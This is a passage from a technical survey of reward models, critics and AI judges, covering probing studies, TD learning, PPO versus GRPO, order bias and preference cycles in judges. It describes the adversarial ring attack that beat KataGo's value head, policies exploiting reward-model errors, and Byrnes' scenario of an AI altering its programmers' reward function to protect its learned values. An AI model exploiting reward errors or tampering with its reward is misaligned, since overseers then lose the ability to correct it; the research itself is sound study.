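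To test what information reward models' hidden states contain, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze a range of reward models and trained a small classifier on each one's hidden states to predict human labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the easier, two-label version of the test, one of the best models averaged 79.6%, with 90.9% on harmlessness but only 71.1% on helpfulness. A baseline built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 75.2%. RM-Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, did slightly better than that top model on correctness, at 74.5%, but scored 54.5% on harmlessness, not far above chance. No model ranked high on all six qualities.

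Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a policy. The reward models with higher probe accuracy produced better policies, with correlations above 0.8 for every quality. Probe accuracy is therefore useful for choosing a reward model, but more data could have improved both probe accuracy and the policies without one causing the other.

A more basic limit of probes is that a hidden state can contain information the score ignores. If the example had a fourth feature, for whether the answer is in French, with a weight of zero, a probe would detect French perfectly even though French had no effect on the score. Wang and colleagues tried to find out which qualities a particular score relies on by measuring how close the answer's hidden state lay to typical hidden states for each quality. That distance doesn't involve the head's weights,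 so it can't establish what the score depends on, but it was useful as a warning sign. When they left out training samples that were far from all the typical states, the resulting policy beat its starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, up from about 57% with ordinary training.

Another approach starts with qualities that people can name. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, scored long answers on nine of them, including completeness, factuality and grammar, and fitted a weighted sum to human choices. The sum predicted those choices about as well as leading AI judges did. Coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights, while relevance and grammar had negative ones. The negative weights probably don't mean that people dislike relevant, grammatical answers. The researchers suggest that the two answers in a pair may hardly differ in relevance or grammar. Qualities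 that tend to occur together can also distort each other's weights. A feature's weight is therefore not a reliable measure of how much people care about it, even when the feature has a name.

Multi-objective reward models have a separate, named output for each attribute they score. ArmoRM, for example, has heads for attributes such as helpfulness, each trained on human ratings of that attribute, and can combine their outputs into a single score. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, the helpfulness heads of ArmoRM and two similar models selected answers with average ratings of about 3.28 to 3.33, compared with 3.20 to 3.27 for the three models trained on pairwise preferences. Separate scores let developers see that an answer scored higher than another on verbosity but lower on correctness, and change how much each attribute counts. But each score is still a learned function of the same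 unlabeled hidden state. The "helpfulness" head predicts the ratings that people gave for helpfulness, and it may do so from length, tone or anything else that correlated with those ratings in the training data.

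## Value heads: forecasts of reward and what they steer

A value head forecasts how much reward will follow from a situation that is still under way, whereas a reward model scores a finished answer. In programs that play board games, the value head's forecasts help choose every move, so it looks more like the utility function of the older theory than a reward model does. The forecasts have a smaller role in training language models, and many developers now do without them.

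### Learning a forecast from a later forecast

The value of a state *s* depends on the policy π that chooses the actions:

*V*^π(*s*) = E_π[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … | *s*]

A critic could learn this by waiting until the end of each attempt and comparing its forecast with the total. Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects the forecast after every step instead. If the policy moves from *s* to *s*′ and receives the reward *r*, the TD error is

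δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

and the update is *V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + αδ, where the learning rate α controls the size of the correction. The sum *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) is a better-informed forecast than *V*(*s*) because it includes one step of what actually happened. Researchers call this bootstrapping, since it trains one forecast on another.

Suppose a robot walks through a hall, a corridor and a kitchen to reach its charger, and receives a reward of 1 when it docks and nothing before. Let γ be 0.9, α be 0.5 and every forecast start at zero. On the first trip, the only error comes at the last step, where δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the kitchen's value rises to 0.5. On the second trip, stepping from the corridor into the kitchen gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the corridor's value rises to 0.225. On the third trip, stepping from the hall into the corridor gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.225 − 0 ≈ 0.20,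 and the hall's value rises to 0.10.

| | Hall | Corridor | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| After trip 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After trip 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After trip 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

### Why a forecast is not a utility

Now suppose the robot's policy changes so that half the time it turns around in the kitchen and never docks. The correct values fall by half, to 0.5 for the kitchen, 0.45 for the corridor and about 0.41 for the hall. The forecasts changed because the robot's behavior changed, although the reward for docking is still 1 and nothing became more or less desirable.

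A change of policy can also reverse which of two states has the higher value. A beginner might win 30% of games from a sharp chess position and 50% from a quiet one, while a grandmaster might win 90% from the sharp position and 60% from the quiet one. Both players want to win, so they have the same utility function, but their value functions rank the positions in opposite orders.

In decision theory terms, a value function gives an expected utility, if we treat total discounted reward as the utility. It combines how good the possible outcomes are and how likely the current policy is to reach them into a single number, so we can't recover either one from it. The optimal value function, which is the expected reward under the best possible policy, doesn't depend on current behavior. But it still depends on how the world works, so locking the kitchen door would lower the value of the hall even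 if everyone's preferences stayed the same.

A value head therefore ranks states by a single number, the future reward it predicts a particular policy will collect from each state. How much this matters depends on whether anything uses the ranking to choose actions.

### Critics in the training of language models

For years, the standard algorithm for RLHF was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the policy. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far.

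PPO raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of tokens that turned out worse. The critic supplies the expectation. When the only reward *G* comes at the end and PPO neither discounts it nor bootstraps, *EVPO* (2026) gives the advantage of the token written in state *s*_t as

*A*_t = *G* − *V*(*s*_t)

Suppose the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the critic's forecast is accurate. The forecast at the start is then 0.9, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.9. Without the critic, those figures would be 1 and 0, and training would strongly reinforce the nine in ten attempts that succeed as usual. The average direction of the updates is the same either way, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so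 an equal push on all of them cancels out. But the updates are much noisier without the critic, so the policy needs more samples to learn the same thing.

The average reward of several answers to the same prompt can also serve as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other answers. If three of four answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, while RLOO gives 0.33 and −1. Neither method has to train a critic, a second network that is often as large as the policy.

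*Back to Basics* (2024) argued that PPO was needlessly complicated for models that already have extensive pretraining. In its experiments, the basic REINFORCE algorithm, which PPO was meant to improve on, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across datasets and models. RLOO also beat PPO. By September 2026, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) described training for reasoning as having settled on methods that replace the critic with a baseline computed from several samples.

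The case for critics is stronger on long tasks. A group average gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but a critic can in principle identify the step where a proof went wrong. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that PPO's critics often don't do this. Their forecasts vary between answers but don't track changes in value within an answer, which the paper calls value flattening. One proposed remedy is a critic that writes its assessment as text instead of producing a number from a scalar head. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that such critics fit a fixed value function better and improve more with model size.

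Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few samples. GRPO caught up as batches grew, but it needed larger batches on longer and more complex tasks. *EVPO* checks whether a critic helps by measuring the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's forecasts explain. When this figure is negative, subtracting the forecasts adds more noise than it removes.

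All of this concerns efficiency, as expected of a component that reduces noise. The critic's forecasts can still influence the policy when PPO bootstraps, because forecasts for later states then replace part of the final reward. If the critic overrates confident-sounding drafts, training reinforces the tokens that make a draft sound confident, even if the finished answer earns no extra reward. Wei and colleagues list the absence of this bias as one of GRPO's advantages. But developers discard the critic after training, so a deployed chatbot doesn't use it.

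*Unlocking the Critic* describes an exception. Its method starts with an ordinary PPO run on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. It then freezes the critic, calibrates its forecasts, partly to prevent a length-related bias, and continues training the policy with the critic's score as the only reward. This can work because the critic's earlier forecasts depend on how the policy will continue, but its forecast for a complete answer only estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The critic is then acting as a reward model, and the policy can exploit its errors.

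### Value heads that choose moves

In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, and in the many programs built like it, the value head remains in use during play. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a network with a policy head, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. Before each move it explores a tree of possible continuations. From the current position it repeatedly walks down the tree, at each point taking the move with the highest total of

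*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions examined after that move, *P* is the policy head's probability for it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of visits to the move, and *c* is a constant. When the walk reaches a new position, the value head scores it, and the search includes the score in the averages for the moves that led there. As a move gets more visits, its second term shrinks, so its average value counts for more. After hundreds or thousands of walks, KataGo usually plays the move it visited most.

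KataGo also trains its policy head to imitate the results of the search, so the value head influences the moves the policy head suggests as well as the moves the search selects. This arrangement closely resembles Millidge's planner, which scores imagined futures and picks the best. If a programmer reversed the value head's sign, the same search would favor losing moves, although the policy head would still suggest winning ones.

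Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed how wrong such a value head can be in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, and then capture the ring.

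The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

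For most of a typical losing game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the search scores future positions with the same value head, so examining more of them helps little until the search reaches the capture. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's hidden activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete on one and broken on the other. The activity was similar through layer 25 and diverged sharply in a few channels at layer 26.

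Such errors also occur without an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a textbook problem in which Black can save a group by letting White capture some stones and then capturing in return. On a scale from −1 to 1, an AlphaZero-style network rated one position in the solution 0.99 for White and the next one −0.61 for Black. Both ratings favored the wrong player. The paper suggests that the pattern was too rare in the network's training data.

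These failures show that a network can lack a feature it needs even when the target is clear. The rules of Go define winning, and the value head had to predict it. The pointers problem, in contrast, concerns what the target is. A value head trained on human approval could have both problems, and a confident score would not show that it had either one.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training restored its win rate to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses, including later versions of that one. They trained fresh attackers against each, with these results when the defended program used 65,536 visits per move:

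| Defense | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| More training from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% |

KataGo's developer had suspected that convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighborhoods, learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. But the transformer, which can relate distant points directly, had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play, because a program trained only on games against itself may never encounter the positions that would correct the error.

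Nine rounds of training produced a program that, given a modest amount of search, beat all the earlier attackers in nearly every game. A new attacker trained with less than 5% of that program's computing power won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a fixed attack took little computing power, but the programs did not learn the general idea of a ring, which the researchers note that amateurs pick up easily, so a small change in the shape of the ring or the stones inside it was enough for the attack to work again.

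### "Value neurons" in language models

A language model may still contain forecasts of success after its critic is discarded, since the policy might compute its own. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such forecasts in models of up to 14 billion parameters. They use "neuron" to mean one number in a hidden state.

Researchers had a model answer problems, gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not, and used TD learning to train a small probe to predict the reward from the hidden state at one layer. They then discarded the probe's lowest-weighted inputs and tested how well the rest predicted success before the model began its answer. Prediction accuracy hardly fell when they kept only 1% of the inputs, which they call value neurons.

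The predictions were useful but only modestly accurate. Xu and colleagues measured the chance that a problem the model went on to solve got a higher score than one it failed, where 50% is guessing. The average across four models and two benchmarks was 67%, compared with 52% for the model's stated confidence and 62% for question length. This comparison somewhat favors the probe, because its reported figure uses whichever level of pruning worked best. In the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. By the end of an answer, the figure for the value neurons was mostly above 80%.

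To find neurons that track TD errors, Xu and colleagues paused the model after each paragraph and had it finish the answer several times. The share of correct endings estimates the value at that point. If a paragraph raises the share from 20% to 80%, its TD error is about 0.6. They trained a second probe to predict errors above 0.3 in size and named the neurons it relied on dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. One of them, neuron 1,517 in layer 5, spiked when a model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The overall relationship was weaker than this example suggests, with an average rank correlation across layers of 0.28 between predicted and actual errors in a 7-billion-parameter model.

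The second probe was still useful. When three models wrote four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest, they solved an average of 72.3% of problems on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. Choosing candidates at random gave 66.1%, and letting the models judge their own candidates gave 67.3%.

Some of these findings transfer to other datasets and models. Probes trained on MATH500 also worked on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, where the value probe scored 69%. The locations of the neurons also carry over between related models. Xu and colleagues picked the top 1% of neurons in a base model and in two models that other developers had made from it with different RL recipes. Each descendant shared roughly 44% of its selected neurons with the base model. This is an overlap of about 0.28 to 0.29, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set,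 while chance would give 0.005. For models from other families, the researchers trained new probes and found that a small set of neurons was again enough, which is a weaker form of transfer.

In causal tests, setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero cut one model's accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6% on average, and zeroing neurons picked by a probe for predicting the next word did no harm either. Factual recall barely changed, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

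Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary and credit an independent, preregistered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of them. They have not ruled out that probes trained on different samples would select different neurons, or that the selected neurons matter because their activity is unusually large. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) supports this caution by explaining that when many neurons carry overlapping information, a probe can pick a small set that predicts a behavior and affects it when altered, even though other sets would have done as well. The contrast with factual recall is also hard to interpret, because recall questions need short answers, while a disturbance in a long calculation has hundreds of tokens in which to cause an error.

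The neurons' activity predicts whether the model will answer correctly, and silencing them makes it less accurate. Even if every result holds, this is evidence of forecasts rather than goals, just as a student can know they will fail an exam they don't care about. Evidence of a goal would require showing that altering the neurons makes the model competently pursue a different result. Many of the neurons were also already present in the base model, before any RL on correct answers. They could reflect how hard a problem looks, which is useful for predicting text whether or not anyone rewards success.

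Xu and colleagues motivate their search with a formula from an idealized form of RL, in which the best policy satisfies

log π*(*a* | *s*) = (*Q**(*s*, *a*) − *V**(*s*)) / τ

where *Q** is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, *V** is the value of the state itself, and τ is a constant. They offer this as an intuition for why a capable policy might contain value information. But the formula fixes only the difference between *Q** and *V**, so a policy could choose perfectly well without representing either.

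### Where an agent keeps its values

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's dopamine system, thinks people who want to align AI should give far more attention to critics, the parts of RL systems that estimate future reward. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, he proposes that what people call their values are close to such estimates, which a critic in the brain computes from unusually abstract representations. On his account, when someone says they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers a release of dopamine.

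The evidence is best for simple cases. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine response shifts from the food to the light, as TD learning predicts. If food follows the light only half the time, the response to the light is about half as large. Herd acknowledges that nobody has comparable data on abstract ideas. He also notes that the response depends on recent experience. Four food pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never received more, but a response perhaps 40% as large in one that has recently received ten. He infers that people are not maximizing any single quantity, so even his brain-based critic is a poor match for a fixed utility function.

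A critic is attractive for alignment because developers could use it to steer the system. Herd imagines a system whose critic governs its plans and gradually trains its habits. Its developers would prompt it to think about human flourishing, see which representations became active, and increase the weights from those representations to the critic. This would be simpler than rewarding good behavior and guessing what the system had learned from it. He is clear that the developers would still have to decide what they want, find the right representations and stop them from shifting later, which is a lot to require. Increasing the weights makes the critic favor whatever activates the representation, and that might be a convincing imitation of flourishing.

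A commenter on the post objected that heroin would excite their reward system enormously, but that it would be wrong to say they prefer heroin. On this account, a lifetime of learning has stored the aversion in the actor, the part that chooses actions. Someone who studied only the reward circuitry would conclude that its owner wanted heroin.

Herd replied that the critic still determines what people choose when they think ahead. Someone who imagines taking heroin also imagines addiction, which the critic scores as terrible. The critic doesn't control habits in the moment, but it trained them, so he attributes the actor's independence to generalization errors. He did grant that the information is probably in both places, and that a person who never thought about the consequences might decide based on the critic's prediction that the heroin would be wonderful. If the same critic can favor or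 reject heroin depending on what the person thinks of, then we can't learn the person's preference from the critic without the world-model that supplies the thoughts.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align brain-like AI, uses nearly the same case to separate reward from value. In *Reward Function Design*, he writes that the reward function would rate an addictive drug as good, while the learned value function rates taking it as bad. A person who plans using the value function therefore avoids the drug. Some people even alter their own rewards, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Byrnes treats this as a warning for designers, because an AI might likewise protect its learned values by changing the reward function its programmers wrote. Updating the value function after that plan has succeeded would be too late to prevent the change.

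Byrnes puts the aversion in the critic, while Herd's commenter puts it in the actor. Part of the disagreement is verbal, since the commenter means the critic's response to heroin once it arrives and Byrnes means the critic's forecast beforehand. But the two accounts also make different predictions about a machine. If Byrnes is right, replacing the critic while keeping the planner should change what the machine avoids. His theory is about a future kind of AI that plans with a learned critic, however, and a chatbot whose critic was removed after training has no such component to replace.

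In an online exchange, Byrnes and Wentworth disagreed about whether a critic could contain the value function at all. Byrnes described a ground-truth reward function and a learned value function, which the agent uses to plan and which training keeps pushing toward the reward function. Wentworth replied that the agent learns a model of its reward function, and that its values are a latent variable inside that model. The model can then include other explanations for reward. For example, it can represent heroin as something that hijacks the reward signal, so that a large reward is not evidence that heroin is valuable. An agent built this way need not try to maximize its reward.

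Byrnes asked how such a variable could control behavior. Something would have to mark one latent variable in the agent's model as the one to act on, and it was unclear what would mark the right variable, or what would happen if the model had no suitable one. He thinks the value function is outside the world-model, and that in the brain the value function is in the striatum and the world-model is in the cortex. An adult may also have a picture of their own values, but that picture is distinct from the value function, just as a mental image of an arm is distinct from the arm.

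Wentworth conceded part of this. People sometimes knowingly act against their values, so whatever directly drives their decisions can't be their values. It can't be their estimate of their values either, or the conflict wouldn't be obvious to them at the time. He tentatively gave up his earlier view that the estimate drives decisions, but he did not accept that the striatum holds the value function. He thought the mind holds only an estimate of that function and that, as with any latent variable, there may be no true value for the estimate to match. He could only guess at how the mark gets attached, suggesting that the part of the mind that models values has a lot of built-in structure.

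That concession makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Byrnes uses "value function" for the component that drives choices, and Wentworth uses it for what the agent cares about. An agent could have both, and the two could conflict, as in a smoker who reaches for a cigarette while wishing not to. Engineers who could read and edit a machine's critic would then have good control over its plans, as Herd hopes, but on Wentworth's account they could still be wrong about its values.

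## AI judges: preferences read from a language model's verdicts

Reward models and value heads end in a layer that outputs a number, but an AI judge outputs words, such as "A" or "7 out of 10", which developers then convert into a number. How close a judge comes to having a utility function therefore depends on how it reaches its verdicts and whether they are consistent with one another.

### Forms of AI judge

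The simplest judge is a general-purpose model prompted to pick the better of two answers to a question, or to rate a single answer. Developers can change the standard it applies by editing the prompt, without any training.

Many prompts also include a written standard. A constitution is a list of general principles that applies to every question, while a rubric is a list of specific criteria, often written for a single question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting reward as

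*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*_k · *s*(*c*_k, *x*, *y*)

where *c*_k is a criterion, *w*_k is its weight and *s* is the judge's score for the answer on that criterion. Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives a weight of 3 to "states the maximum daily dose" and 1 to "is easy to read". An answer with full credit on the dose and half credit on readability scores 3.5 out of 4.

A generative reward model is a language model trained specifically to judge. It usually writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) mention two from 2025 in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. J1 combines RL with a check that the verdict stays the same when the order of the answers changes, and DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles and critiques and combines several judgments.

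Developers now use these forms together in training. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains an agent to write research reports, a judge scores each criterion in a rubric from 0 to 4. The weighted average of these scores makes up half the reward, and the rest comes from format, citation quality and tool use. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge before the policy. Several frontier models apply the rubric to sample answers, and the judge learns to reproduce the median credit they give for each criterion.

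### When a verdict is a linear score

A language model has an output vector *v* for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies each of these vectors by the final hidden state *h* to get a number called a logit, and each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If a judge answers "A" or "B" at once, the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on their two logits, because the rest of the vocabulary cancels out:

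log [P(A) / P(B)] = *v*_A · *h* − *v*_B · *h* = (*v*_A − *v*_B) · *h*

The left side is the log-odds of the verdict. The right side has the same form as a linear reward head, with the weights *w* = *v*_A − *v*_B. The hidden state in the earlier example was (0.9, 0.2, −0.5). If the output vectors are (1.5, 0, 0.5) for "A" and (−0.5, 1, −0.5) for "B", their difference is (2, −1, 1) and the log-odds are 1.1, the same as the reward head's score. The judge then picks "A" about three times as often as "B".

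A judge's hidden state, however, differs from a reward model's because the judge reads both answers together, in a particular order. A reward model reads each answer separately, and under the Bradley-Terry model its log-odds are the difference between the two scores. Swapping the answers must therefore flip the sign of the log-odds. The log-odds must also add up, so that A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Nothing in the judge's formula guarantees either property. The first fails if the judge prefers a different answer when the order is swapped, and the second fails if its verdicts form a cycle.

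A judge that is given one answer at a time and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether it is good is closer to a reward model. Its log-odds of "yes" over "no" are (*v*_yes − *v*_no) · *h*(*x*, *y*). This gives each answer a single score, so preferences based on these scores cannot form cycles.

Reasoning changes the picture. If the judge first writes a text *z*, the hidden state before the verdict depends on *z*, and the overall chance of "A" is an average over all the texts it might have written:

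P(A) = Σ P(*z*) · σ((*v*_A − *v*_B) · *h*(*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂, *z*))

Suppose the judge's reasoning catches an error in answer A half the time, which leads to log-odds of −3 for "A", and misses it the other half, which leads to log-odds of 2. The chance of "A" is 5% in the first case and 88% in the second, so the average is 46%. The prompt and the model determine this average, so a reasoning judge has a definite tendency for each pair of answers. But no fixed set of weights on one hidden state computes the average, and developers can estimate it only by running the judge many times.

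### Verdicts that change with the order of the answers

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and, for 16 of them, measured how often swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. It used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from models of very different ability and then, as a harder test, six answers from the same model. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open-weight judges.

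| Study | Judge | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Median of 16 judges | 9% | 17% |
| Feng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Shaik and colleagues | Four small judges | 17–38% | 32–50% |

The rates are not strictly comparable. Feng and colleagues allowed ties and sampled with some randomness, so their figures include changes that order didn't cause. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning for seven of their 21 judges, which could have raised or lowered their rates. Shaik and colleagues did isolate the effect of order. When they repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, no verdict changed, but swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

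Repeating a comparison is a poor test of a judge, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B, which had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 but chose one position 19 percentage points more often than chance.

The harder tests more closely resemble training, where the answers a judge sees usually come from a single policy. People also struggle with such comparisons. When Feng and colleagues showed different people the same pairs in opposite orders, the verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easier pairs and 33.2% of harder ones. Those figures include ordinary disagreement between people, so they don't measure how much order affects an individual.

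The problem is smaller in better models, but it remains. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, against the general trend. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between original machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw, and many models chose correctly in only one order. The order also affected how long newer models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 reasoned, even when they chose correctly in both orders.

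Some of this instability can be detected in the judge's hidden states. Shaik and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden states just before the verdict to predict whether swapping the order of the answers would change it. For Qwen3-8B, the judge whose flips were best predicted, the probe scored a pair that would flip above a pair that wouldn't 85% of the time, compared with 74% for a predictor based on the verdict's logits. The hidden states therefore contain information about the judge's unreliability that the log-odds don't fully capture, although, as with other probes, this doesn't establish that the judge uses it.

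A judge given the answers in only one order does not satisfy the first premise, because its verdicts rank each answer together with its position, and position was not meant to be part of the outcome.

### Cycles and conflicting ratings

Comparing answers in both orders doesn't guarantee a ranking, because the combined verdicts could still form a cycle. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four older judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, while random choices would give 25%. But eight summaries make 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. On fluency, the share of documents with a cycle reached two thirds for one judge.

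Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found no cycles with six newer judges, including GPT-5.4-mini. They used school texts that people had rated for readability or essay quality, and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed when the order of the two texts was swapped. The main remaining violations of transitivity were triples in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. Such triples are expected from a judge that can't detect small differences, and they are compatible with a single underlying score.

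Their results also suggest that order effects matter less than the rates imply. Five of the six judges gave consistent verdicts on 84% to 97% of the pairs that human ratings placed furthest apart, but on only 57% to 78% of the closest pairs. Across the judges and datasets, consistency on the distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well a judge recovered the human ranking. The correlation for consistency on all pairs was 0.56, which was not statistically significant in so small a sample.

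Feng and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. Comparing six answers in pairs, in both orders, gives 30 verdicts, and the researchers counted the fewest they would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. On the harder test, the average was 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat. Every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, and these pairs account for about 3.8 and 6.5 of the changes. Most of the inconsistency therefore comes from the order in which the answers are shown, and little comes from cycles.

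The strongest evidence against a single score comes from Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight models make forced choices between jokes, between potential victims of a runaway car, between cities by population and between isotopes by half-life. If each item has one score and every choice adds independent noise from the same distribution, the choices obey strong stochastic transitivity, which means that when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models broke this rule more than chance would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

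One of the models, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A model can also break the rule without producing a cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, the ranking is still clear. This helps explain why Brocai and Becker found no cycles. Their method also allowed ties, and readability and essay quality probably involve fewer competing considerations than a choice between victims.

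Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices combine several consistent rankings, like votes in a parliament. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. For Gemma 4 31B, about three rankings fitted best on jokes, but one was enough on the moral dilemmas. They suggest that the rankings reflect different values. That can't be the whole explanation, because two models' answers about city populations, which are a matter of fact, also took about three rankings to fit. Different cues, such as a city's fame and the size of its state, could also produce several rankings.

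Asking a judge for absolute ratings removes cycles, but the ratings often conflict with its pairwise choices. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found conflicts on 23% to 37% of pairs for four judges from 2024. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-Chat's ratings matched its choices on 78% of the easier pairs but only 42% of the harder ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's matched on 69% and 33%. Some conflicts occur because, on a coarse scale, a judge gives the same rating to answers it can tell apart. Ratings also tend to bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that two judges gave average ratings between 7 and 8 even to answers that had lost a comparison, and that ratings changed with the random seed.

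### Making one score from many verdicts

The usual remedy for order effects is to run the judge twice and average. If *s*(1, 2) is the log-odds in favor of the first answer shown, the average is

*s̄*(1, 2) = ½ [*s*(1, 2) − *s*(2, 1)]

which restores the sign rule by construction. Wang and colleagues add the probabilities from the two orders instead. With GPT-4o as judge, this cut the share of four-answer sets with a violation of transitivity from 11.7% to 2.8%. It also hides the conflict. A judge that is certain of A in one order and certain of B in the other gets the same average as a judge that finds the answers equal.

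Averaging the two orders does not make the log-odds add up. For that, developers fit one score per answer to all the comparisons. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a method that separates pairwise verdicts into a part that a single ranking can express and parts that run in loops. Suppose a judge favors A over B by 4, B over C by 1 and C over A by 1. The scores that fit best, in the least-squares sense, are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C:

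| Comparison | Judge's lead | Lead from the scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B over C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The part the fit leaves out is a loop of equal size on every pair, which no ranking can express. Here the fitted ranking is A, C, B. It reverses two of the judge's three verdicts because the one strong verdict outweighs the two weak ones.

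Whether a cycle is worth keeping depends on its cause. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles as noise and filters them out before training a policy, but acknowledges that this can discard real preferences when answers excel in different ways. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that average ratings, like a reward model's scores, can't express cyclic preferences. Little is lost when there are few cycles. Gupta and Kumar compared five ways of ranking summaries, including two that search for the smallest set of verdicts to reverse, and none was consistently closest to the human ranking.

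A judge can therefore supply the single number that the first premise requires, often without much distortion. But that number also depends on the rest of the procedure, including the prompt, the orders in which answers are presented, the averaging method and the other answers in the comparison, so an answer's score can change while the judge's parameters stay the same.
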